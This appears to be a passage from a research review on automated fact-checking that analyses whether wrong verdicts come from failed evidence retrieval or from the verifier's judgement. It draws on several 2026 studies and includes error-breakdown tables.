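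Claude Opus 4.8 may have been more cautious. The prompt for the Llama models includes the label "not enough evidence". If Claude's prompt did too, it was right to choose that label when the passages were useless, but the scoring would usually count this as an error. This explanation is a guess, because the study reports only overall scores for this test.

The gold evidence for AVeriTeC is also more helpful than what even an excellent search engine would usually return. It consists of questions and answers that people wrote while investigating the claim, and an answer can state the fact-checker's conclusion. The high score without evidence may not carry over to other data, because most of AVeriTeC's claims are false and they come from fact-checking websites that the model may have seen in training.

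The direction of the result is still fairly well supported. Two Llama models gained 14 to 22 points from gold evidence on each of four datasets. The gain of six claims on ClimateCheck is much less certain, because it could be chance and the labels are doubtful. When two language models reviewed 40 errors sampled from the study's four datasets, each classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

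### The same claims with easy and difficult searches

Tracing errors requires knowing which passages reached the verifier. For *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) saved these passages for 293 claims. The claims came from AVeriTeC, FEVER (whose claims are based on Wikipedia) and FEVER 2.0 (a harder version). The verifier was Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, which could read up to eight passages per claim.

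The checker ran twice on every claim. It first searched a small collection of only the evidence that annotators had selected, and then a full collection, which was either all of Wikipedia (almost 21 million passages) or an archive of web pages for the claim. The table shows the checker's errors using a single search, on claims that have annotated evidence.

| What happened to the annotated evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
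|---|---|---|
| At least part of it was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The collection had it, but the search missed at least part | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the checker left out at least part | 2 | 3 |
| The verifier had all of it and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The checker did not finish properly | 4 | 2 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors with the small collections came after the search, while most errors with the full collections occurred when evidence was missing. The same claims and model can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on which collections are used. Pavlíček and colleagues say the result for the small collections is partly due to their design, because they made those collections so that almost any search would succeed.

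In 33 of the 56 errors with complete evidence, the checker answered "not enough information" although the annotators had reached a definite verdict. In 15 of these, the model itself did not reach a verdict, often because it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, when a passage called a film science fiction, the model did not infer that the film was not horror.

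In the other 18, the model gave a definite verdict and an automatic safeguard overruled it. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The safeguard detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was still wrong. Another safeguard, meant for claims that report what somebody said, acted on a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" in Nigeria because it mistook "states" for a verb.

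On AVeriTeC, the safeguards lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Factcheck-Bench has no label for this kind of step, so a test based on its verdicts would attribute errors introduced by a later rule to the verifier's judgement.

### Missing evidence is not always the cause

The table makes the full-collection results look more conclusive than they are. For AVeriTeC, a claim counts as missing evidence if the archive lacks even one web page that the annotators cited, although another page might settle the claim. The checker still reached the right verdict on 23 of 60 such claims. Accuracy also fell at least as sharply where the archive contained every cited page (from 26 to 13 correct out of 39) as where a page was missing (from 38 to 23 out of 60). Pavlíček and colleagues therefore describe the categories as gaps in the evidence and do not claim that the gaps caused the errors.

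On the Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the model made 27 errors with either collection. The larger collection led to more errors on claims labelled "not enough information", which the table leaves out. Errors on these rose from 16 to 51 out of 65, and in 48 of the 51 the model gave a definite verdict. The large amount of related text may have made the model overconfident, or it may have found evidence that the annotators had missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether these verdicts were justified.

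The team also tested an agent that could choose its own searches and read further into the sources. With the full collections, it showed no clear gain over the single search, even though it made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, against 55.7% for the single search. These results come from one small model, and the team had used the 293 original claims while developing the system. When they repeated the single search on the full collections, 32 verdicts changed even though the model's input was almost always identical, so small differences mean little.

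In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) also found that retrieval was the main problem. Their checker, which also searches Wikipedia, made 250 errors that they analysed by hand, and the most important cause was failed searches, especially those that returned evidence about the wrong person or thing. Yet accuracy on FEVER fell from 84.7% to 76.2% when they removed the part that chooses the best of 16 candidate verdicts, so that part had been preventing many other errors. The step that causes most errors can therefore change when developers improve another step.

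### Over-strict verdicts on true claims

The clearest evidence for blaming judgement comes from a checker for peer reviews. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, built it to compare what reviewers write about a scientific paper with the paper itself. They inspected 150 errors, 30 from each of five language models:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model had the right passage but was too strict | 83 | 55% |
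| The search missed the supporting passage | 54 | 36% |
| The program could not read the model's output | 13 | 9% |

An over-strict model typically refused to accept a claim because the passage did not repeat a small detail, such as an exact count or a reference to an appendix.

All 150 errors come from a test in which every claim was true, because the researchers took the claims from the papers themselves. The results therefore don't show why a checker misses false claims. The sample also includes 30 errors from each model, so the most accurate model affects the shares as much as the least accurate one. The search was easier than a web search because it covered a single paper that was certain to contain the answer.

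Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also removed the search step by giving the models whole papers. On the same set of true claims, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87% of the time with the whole paper and 90% with the passages from the best search method. The comparison is not exact, because they left out papers that were too long for the model, but it suggests that a lot of irrelevant text can cause wrong verdicts even when the model has all the evidence. Gold evidence helps both by including the right passages and by leaving out the wrong ones. A gold-substitution test separates these effects only if it also tries the right passages mixed with irrelevant ones.

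### What this suggests for Factcheck-Bench

The program in Factcheck-Bench had to search the open web, which is much more like searching the full collections than the small ones. The passages it found were insufficient for a third of the claims. Retrieval is therefore the more likely source of most wrong verdicts, at least for checkers that use a similar search.

But many of these errors could probably be addressed in two ways. When a verifier rejects a true claim because its passages are irrelevant, better passages could correct the verdict, and answering "not enough evidence" would at least avoid the false alarm. Most published tests on the benchmark score only "true" and "false", so even a verifier that detected that its evidence was useless would have to choose one. The score would not show whether the search or the forced choice caused the error.
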